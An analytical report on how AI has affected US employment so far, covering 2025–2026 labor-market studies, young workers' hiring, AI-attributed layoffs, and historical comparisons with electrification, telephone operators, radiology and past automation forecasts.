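The study's method could not detect a difference smaller than about one percentage point. A quarter of the labor force is about 43 million people, so AI could have made roughly 430,000 of them unemployed, adding 0.25 points to the national unemployment rate, without the method detecting it. Finance executives expected AI to eliminate 502,000 jobs in 2026. If the people affected took six months to find other work, about 250,000 more people would be unemployed at any time, an increase this method would probably miss.

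Unemployment data would easily show job losses on the scale of the Great Recession among the workers most exposed to AI. Unemployment doubled from 5% to 10% in that recession, and a similar doubling among these workers would raise their rate from 3% to 6%. If everyone in the most exposed tenth of the workforce lost their job, national unemployment would rise from 4% to 13%.

McCrory revisited the question in a July 2026 essay that drew on 18 months of Anthropic's economic research. Newer data still showed no rise in unemployment among workers in exposed jobs relative to others, Lichtenberg reports. McCrory attributed this to AI's uneven abilities. Claude doesn't handle the full set of tasks for any occupation in the government's database, and people who know a subject well get better results from it and recover more easily from its mistakes.

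His forecast that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment within a year runs to July 2027. Most economic forecasters also expect no sharp rise in unemployment in 2027. Carbonaro reports predictions of about 4.1% from J.P. Morgan, an average of 4.3% from the professional forecasters whom the Philadelphia Fed surveys, and 4.5% from the Congressional Budget Office. These forecasts cover the whole economy and don't isolate AI's effects, and forecasters seldom predict abrupt changes.

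*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, a 2025 working paper by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, measures AI use in Denmark more directly than exposure scores do. It uses a survey that asked workers whether they used AI chatbots, and links their answers to government records of pay and hours. The paper covers about 25,000 employees at 7,000 firms and finds no significant effect on pay or hours, according to Digital Applied (2026). This is good evidence that chatbots hadn't changed much for people who already had jobs, but weaker evidence about people whom firms never hired, and it predates the AI agents of 2026.

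A gloomier November 2026 report comes from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary. It estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 rate (cited in Irwin and Brown 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Its researchers think employers are mostly leaving positions unfilled rather than laying people off.

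AI is unlikely to explain all of this. The decline began only five months after ChatGPT's release, before many firms could have reorganized around it. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The 2005–2019 trend is also a high benchmark, because the labor force now grows more slowly and the economy would probably have added fewer jobs overall even without AI.

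### Young workers in exposed jobs

The household survey includes too few young people in each occupation to track their employment closely, so Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*. Their sample has 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms they could follow from January 2021 to June 2026. They first published their results in August 2025 and updated them a year later.

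They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22–25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The shortfall is:

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19%

Employment of young people in AI-exposed jobs was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of their peers. In July 2025, the same calculation gave 15%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no widespread displacement. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4%, compared with 6% across the sample.

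A 19% shortfall in jobs for young workers in the more exposed occupations can leave total employment nearly unchanged because it affects few people. Workers aged 22–25 are less than 10% of the sample, and 57% of them were in those occupations in 2022. The missing jobs therefore amount to no more than about 1.2% of employment in the sample.

Nearly all of the gap comes from hiring. Since 2022, young people in exposed jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them, and so have other workers. In the example of the portfolio manager and junior analyst, the firm keeps the analyst it has and doesn't hire the next one. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment insurance claims that found tentative signs of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

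The best reason Brynjolfsson and colleagues give for suspecting that AI has reduced young people's employment is that it fell in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them, but not in those where they mostly use it as an aid. The link between automation and falling employment is weaker for older workers. The researchers suggest that AI can replace knowledge learned from textbooks more easily than knowledge picked up on the job, and new graduates have mainly the first kind.

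Massenkoff and McCrory found a similar but weaker pattern in the household survey. The share of people aged 22–25 who started a job in an unexposed occupation held steady at about 2% a month, while the share who started one in a highly exposed occupation fell by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, the rate for highly exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, a barely statistically significant difference. The rate did not fall in this way for people over 25.

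Unemployment among recent college graduates did not spike in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied June to August because graduates enter the labor market in summer, when their unemployment rate is usually almost two percentage points higher. They also thought this might be the first summer in which firms used AI widely enough for an effect to show. Larry Fink, chief executive of the investment firm BlackRock, had worried that the year's graduates could face their highest unemployment in years. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking made the rate almost two points higher, but this broader rate did not increase significantly either.

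These results can all be true. Young people who can't get a job exposed to AI may take a different one, perhaps at lower pay. In the ADP sample, total employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%.

### What else could explain the gap

Critics objected as soon as Brynjolfsson and colleagues published the first version of their paper, according to Fortune (2026). The updated paper adjusts for several rival explanations. The table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, so its figures differ slightly from the 19% above.

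| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

Higher interest rates don't seem to explain the gap. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and employers hire less when borrowing is expensive. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates include construction jobs, which have little exposure to AI, and adjusting for sensitivity doesn't change the result. The sensitivity scores use data from before 2020 and mainly reflect goods-producing industries, so they may miss how the 2022 increases affected offices. The timing is stronger evidence, because the gap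 has continued to widen long after rates peaked.

**Over-hiring and taxes.** Technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back. From 2022, a change in US tax law also stopped companies from deducting the full cost of research, including software development, in the year they spent the money, which made programmers more expensive to employ. If over-hiring or the tax change explained the gap, it should be mostly in technology. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find almost the same gap when they exclude computer occupations, and only a slightly smaller one when they exclude technology firms.

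Occupations exposed to AI also boomed outside technology during the pandemic. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the boom by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Over-hiring doesn't explain the other 17, which came afterward. But the decline began before ChatGPT's release, so at least part of it has another cause.

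Remote work, rather than AI, may explain some of the weakness in junior hiring in jobs exposed to AI, because many of these jobs can be done from home, where junior staff may be harder to train. Using data from online profiles and job advertisements, the economists Lambert and Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI and junior hiring. Accounting for it makes little difference in the ADP data. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was related to remote work, so it remains a possible explanation.

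**Education.** Adjusting for the share of workers with a degree halves the gap and makes it only marginally significant. This could be because something else has happened to graduates, such as worse schooling during the pandemic, or because the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect, since AI is good at what degrees teach. The data can't show which is right, because no occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35% graduates, which leaves no good comparison for jobs that usually require a degree. However, the gap also appears in occupations with few graduates, which pandemic schooling alone can't easily explain.

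The ADP sample may also be unrepresentative. It has too many large firms, and some young people may have found exposed jobs at small ones. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points, and not statistically significant, in the Census Bureau's much broader American Community Survey. Results from the two sources are close for professional, information and financial services but differ for education, health and government.

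Applying the 19% to the whole country would therefore be a mistake. AI probably caused some of the shortfall, because no rival explanation accounts for a gap that is concentrated in automated work, mainly affects young workers and is still growing. But AI's share is very uncertain. A review for Brookings is more cautious, calling claims of harm to particular groups of workers premature.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

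The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that US employers announce and records the reasons they give. Employers attributed 17,375 cuts to AI in the first nine months of 2025, according to AllMind AI's *AI isn't really moving the job market compared to bigger economic factors*. They attributed 12 times as many to economic conditions and 17 times as many to the federal government's cost-cutting drive. The AI total reached about 55,000 by the end of the year, so employers announced more than two thirds of these cuts in the last three months.

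Even 55,000 job cuts are only about 0.03% of a labor force of 170 million. If each person took six months to find work, the cuts would add less than 0.02 percentage points to the average unemployment rate over a year.

An employer's stated reason for layoffs is also poor evidence of their cause. A company that is losing customers or hired too many people may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. Fairlie and Wu quote Marc Andreessen, who called AI a convenient scapegoat and said that until December 2025 it "was not actually good enough" to do the jobs companies were cutting. Andreessen invests in AI companies, so he has reason to play down the harm. A company can also cut staff to pay for AI equipment, in which case AI causes the layoffs without doing anyone's work.

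The count can also be too low. Some employers may avoid blaming AI because doing so would anger their staff, and the count leaves out reduced hiring, where most researchers see a possible effect.

### What finding no effect means

The studies show that AI had not caused large job losses by the summer of 2026, which is evidence against forecasts that predicted them by then. Fairlie and Wu note that Sam Altman has said he expected more displacement by now than has occurred. The absence of large losses is weak evidence against Amodei's forecast, because it extends to 2030.

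The studies can't show much more, because firms were still using so little AI. Korinek and colleagues estimated that in mid-2026 AI was involved in about 1.4% of all US work. Even if AI had done all of that work without human help, and created no new tasks, people would have had only 1.4% less to do. Acemoglu and Amodei would both expect a labor market with that little AI to look roughly normal. Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, reports that firms have been adopting AI faster, but unevenly, and describes the early evidence as "hardly the last word".

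Most of the data also come from a period when AI was much weaker. The ADP records cover 43 months after November 2022, and in most of those months the best systems were chatbots or unreliable agents. The big jump in agents' scores on the Remote Labor Index came only after March 2026. If Andreessen is right that AI couldn't do these jobs until December 2025, AI can't have caused the earlier fall in young people's hiring. The lack of layoffs before that date would not be reassuring either, because AI could not yet have caused them.

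Labor-market data are therefore little help in predicting whether displacement will start in 2027, though they would show large-scale displacement fairly soon after it began. At 10 million displacements a year, the pace that could eventually bring 10% unemployment, AI would displace 430,000 people in about 16 days. Massenkoff and McCrory's method can detect a rise in unemployment of that size, but monthly surveys are noisy, so economists might need a few months to be sure. Slower displacement could continue for a year or more before economists agreed it was happening, especially if it began in a recession, when employers lay people off anyway.

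## How long earlier technologies took to displace workers

Economic historians wouldn't expect AI to have displaced many workers yet. Technologies used across most of the economy, such as electricity and computers, have tended to spread in two stages. Firms first bought them and did much the same work. Years or decades later, firms reorganized around them, and most of the gains in output came then. Economists who forecast small effects from AI by 2030 often cite these delays. If AI follows the same pattern, 2027 would be very early for widespread displacement.

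### How factories adopted electricity

The economic historian Paul David made the best-known case for such delays. In David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, the story starts in 1881, when Thomas Edison introduced central power stations. Factories took about four decades to get half of their mechanical power from electric motors:

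| Year | Electric motors' share of mechanical power in US factories |
|---|---|
| About 1890 | Well under 0.5% |
| 1899 | About 5% |
| 1904 | 11% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% |

The last two figures are from David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, which also explains the delay. A steam-powered factory had a central engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Factories typically electrified in three steps:

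1. The owner added a large electric motor to turn the existing shafts.
2. Several smaller motors each turned a shorter shaft for a group of machines ("group drive").
3. Each machine got its own motor, and the shafts disappeared ("unit drive").

The biggest gains came from the third step. Without shafts to support, a factory could be a light, single-story building with machines arranged in the order that materials moved through them. One department could stop without shutting down the rest. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) places the whole transition between 1880 and 1930.

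Factory owners were slow to adopt electricity mainly because their old plants still worked, so replacing them wasn't profitable. Electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914. Labor also became more expensive when mass immigration from Europe ended, and by the early 1920s hourly industrial wages had risen 50–70% relative to prices in a decade. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929, after about 30 years of growth below 1% a year. US employers don't face the same wage pressure now, since hourly pay rose more slowly than prices in the year to November 2026.

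When the gains from electrification arrived in the 1920s, output per hour in US factories rose by about 5.1% a year, or 64% over the decade. Factories had to sell 64% more to need as many hours of work. They roughly did, so employment was about 10.7 million in both 1919 and 1929. Electrification is therefore good evidence of how long reorganization takes, but not of how many jobs it eliminates.

### How telephone operators lost their jobs

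Machines eventually replaced almost all telephone operators. Early callers told an operator whom they wanted to reach, and she connected them by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1889, Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch that could do this. AT&T, the dominant US telephone company, did not finish replacing its local operators until 1978, according to Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*. Most of the employment figures below are from Price (2019), *Goodbye, Operator*.

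| Year | AT&T system phones with dial service | US telephone operators |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | Almost none (the first were in 1919) | About 178,000 |
| 1930 | 32% | Nearly 190,000 |
| 1940 | 60% | – |
| About 1950 | – | About 342,000 |
| 1960 | – | Under 250,000 |
| 1984 | – | 40,000 |
| 2019 | Complete since 1978 | 1,460 in telecommunications |

The number of operators nearly doubled in the 30 years after AT&T began to replace them, because people made so many more calls.

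Early switches were no cheaper or better than operators, and even after they improved, AT&T had to change much of its business to use them. Besides connecting calls, operators timed them for billing, helped lost callers and handled emergencies. Dialing required new telephones, directories and accounting, and regulators had to approve price changes. Telephone numbers in large cities were an exchange name followed by four digits, and customers couldn't dial the name until AT&T put letters on the dial. For decades, the savings in small towns were too small to justify the equipment.

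Within a single city, though, the change was sudden. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compared cities that switched to dial service before 1940 with cities that didn't. Preparing an exchange typically took two to three years, but the switch itself took minutes. The number of women aged 16–25 working as operators then fell by 50–80%. Ten years later, women who had been operators at the time of the switch were less likely to have a job than similar women elsewhere, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations.

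Younger women who entered the labor market afterward were as likely to find work as before. Many became secretaries or worked in restaurants. But jobs recovered less well in cities where the Great Depression had weakened demand.

The total number of operators in the country grew until mid-century, so national figures didn't show that thousands of women were losing their jobs one city at a time. AI could similarly eliminate call center jobs long before it raises national unemployment. Those losses might happen closer together than the operators' did, because a software company can update every customer's system at once.

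The telephone industry is also a partial counterexample to Amodei's argument that startups will take customers from companies that adopt AI slowly. Some of AT&T's small competitors automated decades before it did, and by 1907 these independent companies had about half of the market. But AT&T controlled the long-distance lines, and Price describes how it used them to defeat the independents or force them to sell. A bank or hospital group with licenses and data that newcomers lack may also survive adopting AI late.

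### Why a recession could bring job losses forward

The Depression's effect on operators fits a broader pattern. In October 2026, Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs examined decades of US data and found that technology displaces few workers when the economy is healthy but many more when it slows (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*).

Briggs's best evidence is the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks, secretaries and machine operators. It held steady in expansions and dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, without returning to its earlier level. A year earlier, two of his colleagues had suggested that this happens because companies use recessions to restructure and lay off people in less productive areas. While profits are good, a company may keep clerks it could already do without.

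Briggs also estimated how many people AI might displace. 赵, in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！*, gives the ratios behind the estimate. In the past, each 1% gain in productivity from new technology led to job losses and departures equal to 0.5–0.6% of workers, and reduced hiring by about 0.2%. Goldman expects AI to raise productivity by 15% eventually, so:

15 × 0.6% = 9% of workers displaced

15 × 0.2% = 3% lower employment from reduced hiring

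Goldman Sachs's displacement estimate was lower in August 2025, at 6–7%, with a range of 3–14%. It assumed the same 15% productivity gain, so the increase since then must come from how it converts productivity into lost jobs, not from greater confidence in AI. Most of the projected displacement depends on uses of AI that firms haven't yet adopted. In 2025, the bank estimated that spreading existing uses across the economy would put only 2.5% of US jobs at risk.

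The speed of the transition matters more than whether 7% or 9% of workers are displaced. Goldman Sachs assumes wide adoption will take about ten years. Nine percent of workers is about 15 million people, or 1.5 million a year over that period. That would add about 0.4 percentage points to the unemployment rate if displaced workers took six months to find new jobs, and 0.9 points if they took a year. If a recession compressed the same losses into three years, the increase would be 1.5 to 2.9 points, on top of the unemployment the recession would cause anyway.

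Briggs's 25 case studies suggest that a recession could increase the job losses caused by new technology. They cover occupations that earlier technology hit hard, including photo processors, typists, travel agents and telephone operators. Employment in them fell by an average of 25% in five years, and by an extra 4% for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. A downturn like the Great Recession, when unemployment rose by five points, would therefore reduce employment in such occupations by an extra 20%.

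A one-point rise in unemployment reduces total employment by about 1% even without new technology, so the recession itself perhaps explains a quarter of the extra 4%. The 25 occupations are also among the worst affected, and there have been few recessions to study. Routine jobs did not come back, which is more convincing evidence that firms had automated the work or found other ways to do without it.

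In most of Briggs's 25 occupations, employment fell more because people left or lost jobs than because employers hired less. The rate at which people left or lost jobs rose in 19 of them, by an average of 3.8 percentage points, while the hiring rate fell in 13, by an average of 0.7. By contrast, nearly all of the decline in young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI since 2022 has come from reduced hiring. That could mean that layoffs won't come until a recession, as Goldman thinks, or that something other than AI explains much of the weak hiring.

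For 2027, the business cycle may matter as much as the next AI model. US recessions began in four of the 37 years from 1990 to 2026, which suggests about a one-in-nine chance in a typical year, before accounting for current conditions. Even if a halt in data center construction caused a recession, employers elsewhere might cut costs by replacing staff with the AI they already had.

People who lose their jobs to technology might not recover quickly. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Goldman had found these workers tend to end up in more routine jobs.

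### The case that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor made the fullest case for a slow transition in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread through the economy as electricity and the internet did, over decades and with people in control of it. The term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages: inventing better AI methods, developing useful products and adopting them. Each stage has its own limits on speed. A company can release a better model every few months, but a hospital still has to learn where the model fails, change its procedures, train staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it on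 hospital patients. After failures like that, careful hospitals will test the next tool for longer. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more people's jobs to consist of directing and checking AI as it does more of the work.

In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated the position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they still argue that how fast AI affects the economy will depend more on human and organizational change than on its capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones.

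Neil Thompson, an economist at MIT, also expects delay because companies in regulated industries often lack the data access and government clearances they would need to use AI, the Miami Herald reports. He therefore expects AI to automate parts of most jobs instead of eliminating them. Acemoglu, who is usually skeptical of fast change, nevertheless predicted on the same podcast that there would be net losses in routine jobs over the next five years.

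The argument that slow-changing institutions will delay job losses from AI has held up better than the argument that AI can't do the work. METR's time horizons and the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly, but neither measures how long a hospital takes to approve a new procedure. But institutions can change fast under pressure. Millions of office workers began working from home within weeks in March 2020, after most employers had resisted it for years. Competition or a recession would put less pressure on institutions than a pandemic did, but could still shorten the delay.

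### Why AI might spread faster

The main reply is that electricity and automatic switching spread slowly for reasons that don't apply to AI. Factory owners had to buy motors and put up new buildings, and AT&T had to rewire its exchanges. AI is software that runs on computers and phones people already have. It can also help install itself, for example by writing the software that connects a company's incompatible databases.

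Some technologies have also spread quickly. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that farmers soon adopted hybrid seed corn where it suited local conditions, because they could plant it without changing much else. They distinguish tasks that stand alone from tasks that are connected to everything around them, as telephone operators' tasks were. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a sudden economic jump depends on companies being able to use AI "drop-in remote workers" without changing much else either.

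A firm may be able to automate the checking of standard invoices separately from its other work, but probably not a junior analyst's job. Using AI also doesn't ensure that regulators will approve a new system or that customers will accept it. If replacing a department with AI took as long to prepare as converting a telephone exchange, a firm that started in mid-2026 would finish preparing between mid-2028 and mid-2029.

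### Access, frequent use and reorganized work

Generative AI has spread faster than any technology with comparable modern data, including the personal computer and the internet, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026). But in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that its use at work had grown only about as fast as the PC's. In late 2024, nearly 40% of Americans aged 18–64 used it, but only 9% of workers used it every workday.

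Firms show a similar gap. The Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they use AI, and in mid-2025 about 9.3% said they had recently used it to produce goods or services. By October 2026, Goldman put the share of US firms with AI in some of their regular work at 23%, and 赵 reports that most of them hadn't built it into every process where they could. (The two figures aren't fully comparable, because in late 2025 the bureau broadened its question to cover AI in any business function.)

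AI use looks even smaller when measured in hours, at between 1.4% and 3.4% of US work hours on the estimates that Korinek and colleagues and Karger and colleagues used. Nobody has a good measure of how many firms have reorganized. Many firms in the New York Fed's survey had retrained workers, but a firm can retrain workers without changing their jobs.

Firms can use a new technology frequently for a long time without reorganizing work around it, as happened with personal computers. David describes how offices in the 1980s bought many PCs but often used them as terminals for the old mainframe or to make reports look better. The PCs did little to change how groups of people worked together. An employee who uses a chatbot to polish emails is using AI in much the same way.

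The best evidence for rapid change is how much customers pay for AI. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to its securities filing. Twelvefold growth is hard to explain unless many customers are using AI heavily. Growth has slowed to 47% over the previous quarter, but revenue would still increase almost fivefold in a year if that rate continued.

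Revenue is less informative about jobs. Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion a quarter comes to $68 billion a year, or about 0.4% of the roughly $16 trillion that US employers spend on pay and benefits. If AI costs a tenth as much as people for the same work, $68 billion would buy work worth about 4% of that spending. But some of the customers are abroad, and some of the work is extra, which nobody would have hired a person to do. A software company can also spend heavily on AI agents for its existing programmers without replacing any of them.

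Electrification gives a rough standard for judging how fast AI would have to spread. From 1899 to 1914, the share of factory power that came from electric motors driving machines on the factory floor grew by 26% a year. If AI's share of US work grew at that rate from 1.4% in mid-2026, it would be about 2% at the end of 2027 and would not reach 12%, the level in Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, until 2035. Reaching 12% by the start of 2030 would require growth of about 85% a year, and the extreme scenario, the only one with unemployment above 10%, would require about 140% a year. The latter is more than five times the growth rate for motors, though far below that of Anthropic's revenue.

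## How earlier predictions of job loss from machines turned out

Since 1960, people have warned several times that computers would soon do most human work, but mass unemployment has not followed. People who predict job losses from machines have usually allowed far less time than the roughly four decades factories took to get half their power from electric motors. The predictions went wrong for different reasons, and some were better than their reputation suggests.

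### Two warnings from the 1960s

Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". (People often date this prediction to 1965, when Simon reprinted it in a book.) It had proved wrong by 1980. But Muehlhauser (2016) points out in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* that Simon didn't expect people to run out of work. In the same passage, Simon predicted that employers would divide tasks by comparative advantage, giving machines the ones where their lead over people was largest. People would keep work that involved rough surroundings, unfamiliar problems or dealing with others face to face.

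Simon was roughly right about which jobs would shrink, even though he was badly wrong about what machines would be able to do. He expected routine, rule-based jobs to decline, and economists later found that they had been declining since 1980. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) concludes that the predictions in Simon's essay "hold up remarkably well". His jobs forecast succeeded because it depended on machines' relative weaknesses, which lasted for decades. Work that involves unfamiliar problems is much less protected from today's AI.

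In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, whose members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum on "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The committee argued that cybernation was breaking the link between jobs and incomes and had already created a permanent jobless class. It declined to say exactly how fast cybernation would advance, but wrote that if automation spread through services as many experts expected, private employers would create no significant number of jobs in the coming years.

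The memorandum had evidence for its prediction, since unemployment had been at or above 5.5% so far that decade, productivity was growing unusually fast, and people were leaving the labor force. Then economic growth picked up, and unemployment fell to 3.5% in the late 1960s, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The memorandum quoted the labor secretary on an economy of 69 million jobs, and by 2019 the BLS counted 163 million.

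Much of the committee's reasoning would fit into a report on AI today. It described the same spiral of layoffs and falling spending as Citrini, and it warned that the unemployment rate misses people who have given up looking for work. It also cited the labor secretary's claim that new machines had, on average, the skills of a high school graduate, 60 years before Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4 to a bright high-school student. But the committee mistook several years of weak demand for a permanent effect of technology. A large tax cut and spending on the Vietnam War soon raised demand. Blaming AI for all of the white-collar jobs missing in 2026 risks the same mistake.

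### The 47% estimate

The most quoted figure on automation comes from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), which estimated that 47% of US workers were in high-risk occupations. Experts on machine learning labeled 70 occupations as automatable or not. An algorithm then scored another 632, using those labels and data on how much each job requires things like originality, persuasion and finger dexterity. Occupations that scored above 0.7 counted as high risk.

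Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". Many readers took their 47% figure as a forecast anyway. *Oops* (2022), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, describes it as an estimate that technology would probably eliminate 47% of US jobs within 20 years, and even the US Bureau of Labor Statistics calls it a forecast of a 47% fall in the number of jobs.

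The two researchers share the blame for this. They described their scores as "a rough timeline" and wrote that they expected the high-risk jobs could be automated "relatively soon, perhaps over the next decade or two". They later gave conflicting accounts of whether their study was a prediction. In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) wrote, "Our study wasn't even a prediction". About two years later, Frey told the New Statesman that it was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there".

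The 47% figure was far too high as a count of jobs lost in the first decade. BLS followed 27 occupations that well-known writers on automation had cited as vulnerable. Employment in them grew by 7.5% from 2008 to 2018, slightly faster than the 6.6% for all jobs. The economists Coelli and Borland (2019) called the study's predictions over six years "anything but accurate".

The forecast did better at ranking occupations. *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?* (Atalay, 2020) found that occupations with high scores grew significantly more slowly than others from 2010 to 2019, and that the scores accounted for 18.5% of the variation in growth. But the scores closely track how routine a job is. Routine work had been declining for decades, so a much simpler rule might have predicted growth almost as well.

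The estimated share of jobs at high risk also depended heavily on the method. Osborne and Frey describe two later studies that started from the same expert labels but used data on individual workers. Those studies put the share at 9% and 14%.

Language models have since changed which jobs appear most exposed to automation. The 2013 ranking put journalists, scientists, software engineers and architects at low risk. In *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne (2023) asked whether they had underestimated what machines would soon be able to do. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, had an AI model score 19,000 tasks and found the highest exposure in management, science and technology jobs and the lowest in maintenance, farming and construction. Those scores did not correlate positively with indices that researchers made before language models. The 2013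 method predicted the 2010s fairly well, but it would have steered people toward many of the jobs that AI can now do best.

Lists of failed AI predictions seldom include those that underestimated progress, but Frey and Osborne's 2023 article contains one. They suggested that language models might already be close to the limit of their abilities, because developers were running short of training data and might not want to pay for much larger models. METR's time horizons have since grown from minutes to about a working week.

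In 2020, a World Economic Forum report expected machines to displace 85 million jobs by 2025, but it also expected 97 million new jobs. People who quote only the first number make a forecast of net gains look like one of losses. Nobody counts how many jobs machines displace or create, so neither number can be checked against official statistics.

### Driverless vehicles came late

Atalay recalls that Google cofounder Sergey Brin predicted in 2012 that driverless cars would be widely available within five years. A year later, Frey and Osborne expected computers to replace most transportation and logistics workers in the first wave of automation. By about 2016, truck drivers had become a standard example of workers about to lose their jobs.

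By some estimates, three million US driving jobs were at risk from automation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics points out that only a little over half of these were heavy-truck jobs, and that some heavy trucks, such as cement mixers, don't drive the long highway routes that suit automation. The number of heavy-truck drivers rose from 1.80 million in 2008 to 2.03 million in 2019, when the bureau expected a slight further increase by 2029.

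Driverless cars took longer to arrive than their developers expected. In 2023, Frey and Osborne wrote that companies were still using autonomous vehicles mainly in structured places such as harbors, mines and warehouses, though robotaxi trials were under way in several cities. Fortune reported that by November 2026, Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. That service came years after Brin's deadline of 2017 and still covers only some cities.

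Trucking may be a poor guide to how long it will take to automate office work. A driverless vehicle has to be extremely reliable before anyone can sell it, because a rare mistake can kill someone, whereas an office worker can correct a bad draft written by AI. Frey and Osborne therefore expected AI to spread faster in low-stakes work such as customer service than on the roads.

### Radiology grew as AI arrived

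In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, told a conference that people should stop training radiologists. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and adding "It might be 10 years". The ten-year deadline has now arrived. Gans, an economist who was there, distinguishes Hinton's prediction about AI from his advice about training, and the advice has turned out to be worse than the prediction.

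AI has outperformed radiologists on benchmark tests since 2017, according to Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, but the models can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when another hospital uses them. US regulators had cleared more than 700 models by 2025, yet only 48% of radiologists used AI at all.

Meanwhile, hospitals wanted more radiologists. *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, in Works in Progress, reports that US training programs offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, and that average income was $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Prices rose by about a third over the same years, so the real gain was closer to a tenth. In May 2026, 7,469 radiology jobs were open, 1,470 of them for more than 60 days, according to Fortune (2026). The trainee radiologist who wrote the New Republic article knows people who chose other careers because of predictions like Hinton's.

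Radiologists spend only 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI did all of that instantly and for free, the gain in output per radiologist would be:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.36) ≈ 1.56

If AI took over image reading, each radiologist could handle about 56% more work, and hospitals would need as many radiologists as they do now only if demand rose by as much. An aging population and wider insurance coverage have been pushing demand up. But AI has not taken over image reading yet, so nobody knows whether demand would rise enough. Radiology is good evidence that high AI test scores don't eliminate a job within ten years, but much weaker evidence that radiologists would keep their jobs if AI did the reading.

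Hinton told The New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

### Declines that did happen, and the official projections

Frey and Osborne put telemarketers among the workers at highest risk, and they were right. Telemarketing jobs halved between 2008 and 2018, although BLS lists telemarketing among the occupations that older computer technology had probably affected, so recent AI may deserve little of the credit. The bureau itself publishes ten-year projections for every occupation, and it had expected a much smaller fall:

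| Occupation | Jobs in 2008 | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 342,000 | −11% | −51% |
| Computer programmers | 427,000 | −3% | −41% |
| Reservation and ticket agents | 168,000 | +8% | −21% |
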